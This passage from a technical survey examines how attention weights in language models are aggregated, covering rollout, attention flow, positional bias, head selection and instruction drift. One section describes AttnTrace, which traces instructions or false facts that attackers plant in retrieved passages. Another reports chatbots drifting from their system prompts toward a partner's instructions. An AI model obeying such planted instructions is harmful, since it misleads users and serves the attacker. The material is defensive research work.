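The size of that figure depends on an assumed equal split between attention and the residual stream. Without the identity matrix, the three tokens would score 0.40, 0.56 and 0.04. Rollout also ignores the lengths of the value vectors and the effects of the feed-forward layers. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) points out that rollout describes how information is routed inside the model, not how much a token influences the prediction.

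Attention flow treats the same numbers as capacities, like the widths of pipes. Every position in every layer is a junction, and an algorithm finds the largest flow *f* from the query position *s* at the top to one input token at the bottom:

$$\max_f \sum_v f_{s,v} \qquad \text{subject to } 0 \le f_{u,v} \le c_{u,v}$$

Here $c_{u,v}$ is the capacity of the link from *u* to *v*, taken from $R$, and inflow must equal outflow at every intermediate node. A path can carry at most the capacity of its smallest link, whereas rollout multiplies the link weights along the path. In the example, the path from token 3 through position 2 to token 1 has capacities 0.4 and 0.25, so token 1 gets a flow of 0.25. Token 2 gets 0.4 along each of two separate paths, for a total of 0.80, and token 3 gets 0.60. Rescaled to sum to 1, the flows are about 0.15, 0.48 and 0.36.

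Those figures come from solving a separate problem for each input token. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) shows that a joint solution for all tokens is often not unique. In the example, the total flow out of token 3 is at most 1, and a solver can reach that total while token 1 receives anywhere from 0 to 0.25. This non-uniqueness undermines an earlier argument that attention flows are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among contributors. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a term to the problem that makes the solution unique, but they built their method for encoders, which read a whole text without a causal mask.

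### The tests of 2020

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer encoder. It read a sentence up to a missing verb and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural, with an accuracy of 0.96. They estimated each word's importance by replacing the word with an "unknown" token and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives rank correlations between this importance and the attention scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

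| Scores computed up to | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Layer 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Layer 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow performed much better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer did nearly as well, so a good part of the improvement comes from avoiding the raw weights of deep layers, where every position mixes information from several tokens. The correlations also varied widely between sentences.

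The advantage almost disappeared on another task. In a DistilBERT model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Neither model had a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a decoder both methods would favour the first tokens, and advised users to correct for the number of positions each token can attend to. Others later applied rollout to decoders despite this warning.

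### Why rollout drifts towards the first token

Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of every attention matrix is (1, 0, 0, …). Each multiplication can move a token's score to earlier positions but never to later ones. Whatever reaches the first position stays there. Repeating the matrix from the example through more layers gives these rollout scores for token 3:

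| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With 32 layers, a common depth, rollout attributes practically everything to a token that token 3 never attends to.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this happens for any text. They considered attention without residual connections and assumed limits on the query, key and value matrices. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so under these limits every visible position receives at least some small weight $\epsilon$. After *t* layers, the cumulative score of position *j* is then at most

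$$C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\epsilon\bigr)^t$$

where *C* is a constant below 1. This shrinks to zero for every position except the first. Sliding windows slow the drift without stopping it, because information can still move back one window at a time. With 1,001 tokens and a window of 101, the last token needs ten layers to reach the first.

How fast the drift can be is clear from the simplest case, in which every head attends evenly to all visible positions. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the result of multiplying such layers in a long text. If *x* is the position as a fraction of the text's length, the density of the final token's score is

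$$\frac{1}{(L-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{L-1}$$

The first tenth of the text receives 10% of the score after one layer, 33% after two, 60% after three and 97% after six. No head in this model gives early tokens extra weight, so their share grows only because more paths lead back to them.

Residual connections slow the drift toward the first tokens by keeping content where it is. If attention has a fraction $\alpha$ of the weight in each layer and the residual stream has the rest, the path that follows the residual stream through all $L$ layers, and so stays at the last token, has weight $(1-\alpha)^L$. In a model with 24 layers, that is about 0.08 for $\alpha = 0.1$ but only $6 \times 10^{-8}$ for $\alpha = 0.5$, the value built into rollout. Averaging with the identity roughly halves the number of attention steps on a typical path, from 24 to 12, but 12 steps are still more than enough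 for the first tokens to dominate.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replaced the fixed half with a value measured separately in each layer. They compared the lengths of the residual stream before and after attention with the length of what attention added:

$$\lambda_\ell = \frac{\lVert X_\ell \rVert + \lVert \mathrm{Attn}_\ell \rVert - \lVert X_{\ell-1} \rVert}{2\,\lVert X_\ell \rVert}$$

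Here $X_\ell$ is the residual stream after the attention part of layer *ℓ*, and $\lambda_\ell$ replaces the one half given to attention. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared three versions of rollout with gradient-based influence, using ten models and three collections of text. They measured the difference between two profiles as the average distance the score would have to move along the text to turn one into the other, divided by the text's length.

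| Treatment of the residual stream | Mean distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.62 |
| Fixed at one half | 0.60 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 |

The usual correction was therefore almost useless in these decoders. The measured version did much better, but the test covered average profiles over positions, not the importance of particular words. For some models, the researchers removed the content of the text from the attention scores. A close match shows that measured mixing captures a model's general preference for certain positions, but whether it helps explain a single answer remains untested.

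Networks do favor early tokens to some extent. In an untrained 24-layer network, Chowdhury measured how strongly each input affected the final position and found a U-shape, with high influence at both ends of the text. Training added sharp local peaks but kept the overall shape. Standard rollout exaggerates the influence of the earliest tokens and nearly erases the high influence of the latest ones.

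### Rollout applied to decoders

Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, tried rollout on two decoders with about 6 billion parameters, one for text and one for images with text. They added the target answer to the prompt and collected rollout scores from the answer's positions. Their own method, AtMan, weakens attention to one part of the input at a time and measures how much less probable the answer becomes. They did not test attention flow because it requires too much computation. Abnar and Zuidema put the computation for flow in proportion to $L^2 n^4$ for *n* tokens and *L* layers, against $Ln^2$ for rollout. For 2,000 tokens and 32 layers, that is about a hundred million times as much.

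For images, the measure was the fraction of the total score that fell on the labelled object. Rollout reached 43.6% and AtMan 65.5%. The objects covered 56% of the image on average, so giving every patch an equal score would have reached about 56%, more than rollout did. On questions about a text passage, rollout put 23.1% of its score on the answer and AtMan 73.7%. Answers averaged 3.4 tokens in passages of about 153, so rollout did far better there than an even spread would have.

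In the images, the concentration appeared at the last two patches, not at the first token as the theory predicts. Deiseroth and colleagues suspected that the causal mask was responsible. The drift described by Wu and colleagues can't be the whole explanation, because it would favour the first patch. The last patches can attend to the entire image, so the model may use them to collect information for the text that follows, though the paper doesn't test this. Leaving out the final patch improved the scores, but it also meant that explanations could no longer include that patch.

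Lan and colleagues later got a similarly poor result for rollout with Llama-3.1-8B. They used 350 questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage and checked how well each method ranked the answer's tokens above the others. Rollout scored 0.147 and random numbers scored 0.113, where a perfect ranking scores 1.

### Consistency across layers

Lan and colleagues designed their own rule, the Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score or MACS, to find tokens that receive strong attention in every layer. At each decoding step, it takes the weight of every head on each prompt token *i* and adds an equal share of that head's weight on the response so far. Call the result $r_i^{(\ell,h)}$. The score is then

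$$C_i = \prod_{\ell} \Bigl(\alpha \max_h r_i^{(\ell,h)} + 1 - \alpha\Bigr)$$

The maximum keeps only the strongest head in each layer, and the product is high for tokens with a strong link in every layer. The term $1-\alpha$ is a floor, so one layer without attention doesn't reduce the score to almost nothing. Lan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8 and then express each score in standard deviations from the average prompt token.

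On the ranking test, MACS scored 0.601, compared with 0.565 for a gradient-based method that needs more computation. To test faithfulness, Lan and colleagues hid prompt tokens from the model, once starting with the highest-scoring tokens and once with the lowest, and compared how much each order damaged the answer. MACS scored 0.315 on this test, the gradient method 0.323 and rollout 0.082.

Replacing the formula's maximum over heads with a mean lowered the ranking score from 0.601 to 0.570, and removing the floor lowered it to 0.546. Leaving out the share of attention to the response barely changed the score (0.600). Including this share accounts for relay only crudely, since it assumes that generated tokens carry information from all prompt tokens equally.

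The ranking scores also depend on which decoding step is used. For each question, Lan and colleagues reported the step at which a method ranked the answer best. A user could not identify this step without already knowing the answer. For MACS, it came before the step that predicted the answer's first word in 97.68% of cases.

The size of the floor can change which condition scores higher. In the example with conditions A and B, with one head per layer, the product is 0.163 for A and 0.168 for B when $\alpha$ is 0.8. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the order reverses, with 0.420 for A and 0.413 for B. Lan and colleagues found that $\alpha$ hardly affected their results, with a ranking score of 0.599 at both $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. However, they compared tokens within one prompt, and small differences between conditions may be less stable.

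Multiplying weights across many layers also exaggerates the differences between tokens' scores. With 32 layers, a token whose highest weight is always 0.9 scores about 150 million times as high as one whose highest weight is always 0.5. The ranking is still usable, but the depth of colour in a heatmap is no longer a sensible guide to relative importance. An attention sink at the start of the prompt would probably rank first. The ranking test avoided this problem because it scored only the passage and left out special tokens.

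### Models that mix several kinds of attention

All these rules assume that every layer has a comparable row of weights, which is no longer true of many models. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses two current model families, Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.6. In both, only some layers, called global layers, attend to the whole context. The others use a sliding window or Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, so that their computation per decoding step doesn't grow with the length of the text.

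Suppose a model has one global layer and five sliding-window layers that reach back 1,024 tokens, and each layer gives an instruction 0.30 of its attention weight when the instruction is within range. The mean across layers is 0.30 at first. When the instruction passes out of the window, the mean drops to 0.05, although the global layer's weight has not changed. A chart of this mean over a long answer would show a sudden loss of attention caused entirely by the architecture.

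Averaging only over the layers whose attention window includes a given token avoids the drop, but then the denominator varies by token and the scores no longer sum to 1. Reporting global and local layers separately is clearer, although short inputs may not reveal a difference between them. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), attention from certain marker tokens to their own names was 5.1% in global layers and 5.6% in local ones. The inputs were only 101 tokens long, so a 128-token window excluded little or nothing.

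In sparse attention, a layer reads only a selected part of the context. The tokens left out get zero weight, and which tokens these are changes from step to step. The softmax then divides the weight among fewer tokens. In the earlier example, where "France" had a weight of 0.62 and "capital" 0.23, leaving out "capital" would raise the weight of "France" to 0.81, even though its score before the softmax stayed the same.

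In the method of Ho and colleagues, the selection is visible because the model writes tags that open or close parts of the context to its global layers. In one example, the model is asked how long after its founding a company went public. It opens one section and quotes the year 2003, opens another and quotes 2011, then closes the whole document and subtracts. When it produces "8", the document has zero weight in every global layer, but the answer still depends on it through the two copied years. Over 15 long-text tasks, Gemma-4-31B could attend to 48.6% of the earlier tokens under these selections, and its accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points below normal.

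Linear attention has no softmax at all. In its simplest form, the output at position *i* is

$$\sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

The coefficients $q_i \cdot k_j$ can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they aren't shares of a total. The layer also doesn't store them, because it keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of separate keys and values. Gated DeltaNet also fades and overwrites parts of that summary as new tokens arrive.

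A "mean over all layers" in such a model usually covers only the layers with softmax weights, which in Qwen3.5-4B are 8 of 32. The missing layers are a more serious problem for rollout, which needs a matrix for every layer. Skipping the other 24 amounts to treating them as the identity, which wrongly assumes that they move no information between positions.

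## How conclusions change with the layers and heads chosen

A plain average counts every head equally, although heads differ greatly in what they attend to. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes an example in which the small model Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of an American football game and asked about one kicker's shortest field goal. A head in layer 19 attended to 27, 21 and 25, the distances of his three field goals. Two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, attended to words with no obvious connection to the answer.

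### A coefficient for each head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues let the data decide how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, gives head *h* of layer *ℓ* a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$. If the model takes *T* steps to write a sentence, the score of a source *s*, such as a passage in the prompt, is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h} \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j \in s} A[t,\ell,h,j]$$

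When the heads have equal coefficients, the weighted average of their attention is the plain average. Suppose one head gives passages 1 and 2 attention shares of 0.30 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.35. The plain average ranks passage 2 higher, at 0.225 against 0.175. With coefficients of 0.9 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, passage 1 ranks higher, at 0.275 against 0.125.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid a random half of the source tokens from the model and recorded how probable its original sentence remained. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, which took about 64,000 runs of the model. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted the changes in probability as well as possible. Once the coefficients are learned, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

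They judged the scores in two ways. The top-*k* drop measures how much less probable the response *Y* becomes when the model loses the *k* highest-scoring sources:

$$\log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k)$$

If removing the top five sources cuts the probability from 0.30 to 0.03, the natural log of the probability drops by 2.3. This test checks only whether the method finds the most important sources.

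The linear datamodeling score checks all the source scores together. Researchers remove many random sets of sources, add up the scores of the sources that remain, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the response's actual probabilities. Suppose passages A, B and C score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. By these sums, the response should be most probable with A alone (0.5), less probable with B and C (0.4), and least probable with C alone (0.1). If the measured probabilities are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.02, the predicted order of the first two is wrong and the rank correlation is 0.5. This kind of error can arise when B and C matter mainly in combination, because adding separate scores doesn't account for their combined effect.

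In the comparison, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news and answered questions from supplied texts. A third model, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had its final answers traced to its earlier reasoning. AT2 beat plain averaging on both measures in both kinds of task. It came close to a method that runs new ablations for every answer, even when that method used many of them. Plain averaging did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues had earlier found that it works well for some models and very badly for others.

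A possible reason is that the large learned coefficients in Phi-3.5-mini cluster in the middle layers, whereas those in the other two models are spread more evenly across the layers. An average over all layers of Phi-3.5-mini may therefore include many heads whose attention indicates little about influence. Because the models differ in this way, a rule of reading the middle layers does not transfer from one to another.

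AT2 also improved answers on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring passages and let the model answer again. Selecting passages with AT2 improved the answers more than selecting them with plain averaging or with 32 ablations per question.

The coefficients account for differences between heads but not between decoding steps. AT2 averages over all the tokens in a generated sentence, so it can still miss a passage that matters for only one word. Its success shows that suitably weighted attention can predict which sources a sentence depended on, but it doesn't show that any single row of attention weights can.

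### When several passages would give the same answer

Tracing attacks on a model is a harder test, because the researchers know which passages caused the output. An attacker hides instructions or false facts in the documents a model reads, and an investigator has to find them from the model's output. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) starts with a plain average of attention weights over all heads, layers, response tokens and passage tokens, and identifies two reasons why this average can fail.

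Attention weights can be noisy within a passage. Much of the attention falls on a few tokens, called attention sinks, which are often full stops, and the weights on the remaining tokens carry little information. Wang, Geng and colleagues suspect that the full stops collect the content of their sentences. If so, discarding them along with the empty sinks would remove useful evidence.

The other reason is dispersion. If five passages push the model towards the same output, they split the same attention weight. In the simplest case, *m* tokens have identical keys, so a query must weight them equally and none can receive more than 1/*m*. Wang, Geng and colleagues proved a looser bound for keys that are merely similar. When they planted more malicious passages but kept the total length of the text constant, the largest weight on any malicious token fell.

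AttnTrace averages attention over only the five tokens with the largest weights in each passage. It also runs the model 30 times, each time with a random 40% of the passages, and averages the results. If the attacker planted five passages, only two are present in a typical run, so they compete less for attention. The table gives each method's precision for Llama-3.1-8B, which is the fraction of the five passages it named that were malicious. The attacker planted instructions in the first three datasets and false facts in the last three.

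| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Many random ablations | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

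AT2 beat plain averaging on every set of planted instructions and lost to it on every set of false facts. Dispersion can't explain the reversal, since it affects both methods. Wang, Geng and colleagues' explanation, that the important heads depend on the task, fits better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their coefficients carried over well between datasets, but those datasets contained ordinary questions and summaries, not attacks.

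AttnTrace still averages over every head, layer and response token. Its large gain over the plain average came entirely from changes on the source side, so treating heads equally was not the main obstacle in this task. AttnTrace is also slower, taking about 8.5 seconds per answer on NQ instead of 0.8.

The row for removing one passage at a time shows why ablation may be an unreliable standard for judging attention. If an attacker plants five passages and any one of them is enough to produce the output, removing one barely changes the output because the other four remain. The removed passage looks harmless, although it would have caused the same output alone. Low agreement between attention and single ablations can therefore result from redundant text rather than misleading attention.

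Wang, Geng and colleagues also traced answers from models whose weights they could not see, by feeding the answers to Llama-3.1-8B and reading its attention. With three planted instructions, they found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's outputs, against 93% for Llama's own. This is useful to investigators, but it also makes a good score on this task weak evidence of how the model that wrote the answer works internally. Averaged attention likewise gives similar results across models for which words in a document matter.

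### Patterns confined to some layers

Averaging over layers can also hide a pattern that changes with depth. In *LayerCake*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divided the tokens of each question in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, into punctuation, content words such as "sport" and "Japan", and function words such as "the". They measured each group's share of attention at the first answer token in each of the 32 layers of LLaMA 2-7B.

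| Layers (counted from 0) | Main pattern |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Punctuation receives the most attention |
| 5–16 | Attention shifts towards content words |
| 17–27 | Attention to content words declines |
| 28–31 | Attention to content words rises again |

Attention to content words rose between layers 5 and 16 and fell between layers 16 and 27. A researcher could therefore report either trend depending on which layers they compared, and an average over all 32 layers would hide both. Function words received little attention at any depth.

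The "punctuation" group includes the marker at the start of the text, a typical attention sink that received strong attention in nearly all layers. The early dominance of punctuation may therefore be due in large part to this one token. The groups also differ in size, which attention shares don't correct for. The study covers only one decoding step.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues blocked attention to one group of tokens within one range of layers. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell most when they blocked attention in the early layers. Blocking punctuation reduced accuracy more than blocking the other groups, while blocking function words had little effect. In one case, they blocked punctuation in the early layers and content words in the middle ones, and the model's answer to a question about Japan's most popular sport changed from "Baseball" to "Sumo". These results support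 a difference between layers, but the punctuation group included the start marker, so the damage from blocking it may come from removing the heads' attention sink.

A second example concerns only the first few layers. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) inserted a long row of slashes between the system prompt and a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.3% to 74.6%, and five other models also improved, some by less than a point. To find out why, they averaged the attention weight that each original token received from all later positions, with and without the slashes. Adding the slashes noticeably and consistently lowered this average in the first layer, but they found no systematic relationship in layers 2 and 3.

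The first layer is special because the vector at each position still depends only on its own token. The slashes therefore leave the other tokens' content unchanged and mainly reduce their weights through the softmax. In the earlier example, ten extra tokens, each with a score of 0, would lower the weight of "France" from 0.62 to 0.48 and multiply every other original weight by the same factor, 0.76. From the second layer on, the vectors already contain the effect of the slashes, which changes the queries and keys, so an original token's weight can rise as well as fall.

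The paper is inconsistent about how far the regular effect extends. The appendix on layers 1 to 3 limits it to the first layer, while another appendix, with plots for more heads and models, reports it in most layers. Until someone resolves this, the effect is safe to claim only for the first layer of the model in the detailed comparison.

The link to accuracy is even weaker, because lower attention to the prompt in layer 1 can't by itself explain the improvement. Inserted question marks also take up attention, but in a separate test they lowered MATH-500 accuracy in three of six models, including from 72.4% to 69.6% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This happened even though Shi and colleagues had picked the number of insertions that worked best for each kind of token.

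### Heads that retrieve

Researchers can also select heads by their function instead of choosing layers. The best-known example is retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text. *DySCO* (2026), which presents a method for improving answers to long prompts, reports that they make up less than 5% of all heads, so a plain average over heads can hide their attention patterns.

The original method for finding retrieval heads uses a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model has to repeat a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text. A head counts as copying a token if its largest attention weight is on that token in the hidden sentence when the model writes the same token. Its retrieval score is the fraction of the hidden sentence that it copies. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) notes that a head counts as a retrieval head if its score reaches a threshold that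 the researcher has to set.

The definition misses heads that find relevant text without copying it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore ranked heads by how much attention the words of a question give to the passages that answer it:

$$\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\;\sum_{j \in D^*} a_{i,j}$$

Here *q* is the set of question positions and $D^*$ the set of positions in the relevant passages. The two definitions pick quite different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, their top-32 lists share only 8 heads, though chance would give about 1. Disabling the top 32 by the new definition made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Disabling the old definition's top 32 did much less harm, even though that definition came from the needle test.

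The choice of examples matters less than the choice of definition. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues used three separate sets of 128 questions to select the top 64 heads, any two selections shared at least 50 heads and worked equally well. The top 64 heads under the two definitions had only 32 in common.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then used attention from different groups of heads to find relevant passages. In the table, BEIR is a collection of search tasks scored by ranking quality, and LongMemEval tests whether a method can find facts in long chat histories. Higher scores are better on both.

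| Heads | Llama-3.1-8B, BEIR | Llama-3.1-8B, LongMemEval | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 at random | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| 16 by copying | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| 16 by attention from the question | 47.5 | 85.6 | 31.9 | 83.2 |

The other columns suggest that the choice of heads matters, although comparing all heads with copying heads on BEIR using only Llama would suggest that it hardly does. All these scores come from the question's tokens during prefill, so they don't show what happens as the model generates its answer.

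### A fixed set of heads at a changing step

Both definitions produce one list of heads per model. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the heads on such a list are the ones active at each decoding step. They applied the copying definition token by token, using random strings as the hidden information so that no model could have seen it in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once.

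Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with a fixed top 20 using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Its average was 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B and ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across five models. With a fixed top 100, Llama's average fell to 0.12. They concluded that even a larger fixed set misses most of the active heads.

The numbers instead indicate that the active heads come mostly from a stable pool of about a tenth of the model's heads, with rare exceptions. The Jaccard index is low whenever one set is much larger than the other. Even if all 13 active heads were in the top 100, the index would be only 0.13, so a value of 0.12 means that the top 100 contained nearly all of them. For the top 20, a value of 0.35 corresponds to roughly 8 or 9 of the 13.

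Within that pool, the index between neighbouring steps was 0.28, so fewer than half of the active heads stayed active for the next token. A chart of one retrieval head at one step may show it inactive, while an average over the pool would still show retrieval by the others.

Lin and colleagues also disabled the heads that were active at each step, which ruined the model's performance on the needle test. Disabling the same number of top fixed heads did less damage. This comparison favours the active heads by design, because the researchers identified them by their attention to the token the model was about to write.

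The difference was smaller in a practical test where models answered HotpotQA questions using only the parts of the text that five chosen heads attended to most. Either a small network predicted the best five heads at each step, or the researchers used the same five throughout. The table shows F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Heads chosen at each step | Fixed retrieval heads | Fixed random heads |
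|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.559 | 0.510 | 0.376 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.499 | 0.539 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.358 | 0.343 | 0.280 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.384 | 0.379 | 0.375 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.269 | 0.251 | 0.111 |

Choosing heads at each step clearly helped in one model, helped slightly in three, and hurt in Llama-3.2-3B. Lin and colleagues suggest that a small model has too few heads for each to specialise. In Llama-2-13B, randomly selected heads did almost as well as the chosen ones. The value of selecting heads depends on the model about as much as the value of averaging does.

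### Comparisons with human reading

Some researchers compare attention with eye-tracking data, which record how long readers look at each word. Their results also depend on how they aggregate attention. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which extends such comparisons to chatbot responses, lists earlier studies that used early layers, final layers or several layers together. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), a review, describes varied patterns of agreement and notes that studies also measure agreement differently.

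*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (2022) compared attention in BERT, RoBERTa and T5 with the gaze of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. An older model of eye movements, the E-Z Reader, had already matched human reading well. With attention flow, the transformers correlated with the human data about as strongly as the E-Z Reader, though less so on nouns and names. A study that used only the final layer's raw weights might have ranked the transformers differently against the E-Z Reader.

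Attention rollout could give yet another result, since Abnar and Zuidema found that it concentrates on fewer words than attention flow does. But a closer match with human readers would make an explanation more plausible, not more faithful, so it would not show which aggregation method is right.

### When an average is good enough

Averaging across heads reduces random variation between them and leaves the researcher fewer chances to pick the heads that support a favoured conclusion. If a researcher tests 1,024 heads separately for a difference between two conditions, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 51 heads will seem to show a difference even if none does.

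A simple calculation shows how much averaging can help and what it costs. Suppose that 51 heads respond to a relevant passage, that the response of each is as large as its random noise, and that the remaining 973 heads contain only noise. If the noise is independent between heads, the ratio of signal to noise is

| Heads used | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| One responding head | 1.0 |
| Mean of all 1,024 | 1.6 |
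| Mean of the 51 responding heads | 7.1 |

A plain average over heads works better than any single head, even a well-chosen one. Selecting the right group of heads works far better than the plain average, but a wrong selection may contain no signal. Averaging also can't remove errors that heads share, such as attention to a common sink. Zhang, Yin and colleagues reduce these errors by repeating the measurement with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracting the result.

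With that correction, averaging all heads can work nearly as well as using carefully selected ones. On BEIR's usual task, reranking passages that a keyword search has already ordered, averaging all heads of Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.5, against 49.7 for the selected heads. On LongMemEval, it placed 85.3% of the relevant items in its top ten, against 91.8%. But good results on one model may not carry over to a larger version. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, averaging found only 58.2% of the relevant items, against 88.3% for the selected heads.

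An average of attention over heads and layers is adequate for ranking passages in a long text if someone has checked the ranking against ablations on the same model and a similar task. The check should remove groups of passages as well as single ones, in case several contain the same information. An average is also a reasonable summary when separate averages for early, middle and late layers lead to the same conclusion. It is not adequate for claims about a small group of heads, because it can hide their attention, or for showing that a model ignored an instruction.

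## What published claims about model behaviour rest on

Several published claims about model behaviour depend on attention averaged over many heads or taken from a single head. Some papers report only that attention and a behaviour changed together, while others show that attention predicts the behaviour in new texts. A claim that attention causes a behaviour needs an experiment that changes the attention and measures the behaviour.

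### Instruction drift

Chatbots can stop following their system prompt during a long conversation, a problem called instruction drift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed that this happens because attention to the prompt decays. They gave two copies of a chatbot their own system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question, and a short program scored the reply from 0 to 1. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less and gradually adopted its partner's instruction. GPT-3.5 kept to its prompt better, but its score still fell by 10%.

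The attention evidence comes from a different model, LLaMA2-7B. Li and colleagues plotted the system prompt's attention share in one of its 1,024 heads, the 11th head of layer 24, over 12 conversations. The share dropped sharply from one reply to the next but stayed roughly level within each reply. They write that this shows "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and attention decay. Even this claim is too strong, because they measured drift in one model and attention in another. An appendix shows that the system prompt's share is larger in the chat version of LLaMA2-7B than in the base version, so the share can differ between closely related models.

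Dilution alone would not keep the prompt's share of attention level within a reply. Suppose that the system prompt has 20 tokens, every message has 200, and the head spreads its weight evenly. The prompt's share would fall from 3.2% to 2.4% during the chatbot's second reply, and to 2.0% by the start of the third. A level share within a reply therefore means that the average prompt token gained weight relative to the other tokens as the reply grew. But some of the drop between replies is dilution from the partner's new message. The enrichment ratio would show how much of the drop dilution does not explain, but the paper reports only the share.

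Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the pattern. In a simplified model without feed-forward layers, the vectors of generated tokens stay close to the cone spanned by the system prompt's vectors (all sums of those vectors with positive coefficients). Messages from the partner can widen this cone. If the partner's tokens were random, the cone would almost certainly fill the whole space after about 4*D* of them, where *D* is the length of the vectors. For LLaMA2-chat-70B, *D* is 8,192, so that would take more than 32,000 tokens, about eight times LLaMA2-7B's context window. The cone can widen with fewer tokens, but its size is only an analogy for the attention share, which the theory doesn't derive.

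The same paper includes an intervention, called split-softmax. If the system prompt has a share $\pi$ in some head, the method raises it to

$$\pi' = \pi^k \qquad (0 \le k \le 1)$$

and scales down the other weights so that the row still sums to 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.32. Li and colleagues applied this to every head of LLaMA2-chat-70B in conversations of 16 turns, using five system prompts. The model followed its prompt better but lost accuracy on MMLU. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax worked as well as repeating the system prompt during the conversation, or better.

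This experiment shows that extra attention to the prompt improves compliance, but not that lost attention caused the drift. If lost attention were the cause, restoring it should help most late in a conversation, when the prompt's share of attention is lowest. But split-softmax did better than repeating the prompt in the early turns and worse in the later ones, with a similar loss of accuracy. This result doesn't refute the explanation, because a repeated prompt also attracts attention, but it gives the explanation little support.

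In multi-turn conversations, Xiang again found that a boost that grows with the text helped no more than a constant one. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, also improved instruction following by raising the share of attention on user-marked parts of the prompt. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a theory of why such methods work. In this theory, a model fails to follow an applicable instruction when competing content dominates the model's update, so a boost can help even if attention to the instruction never declined.

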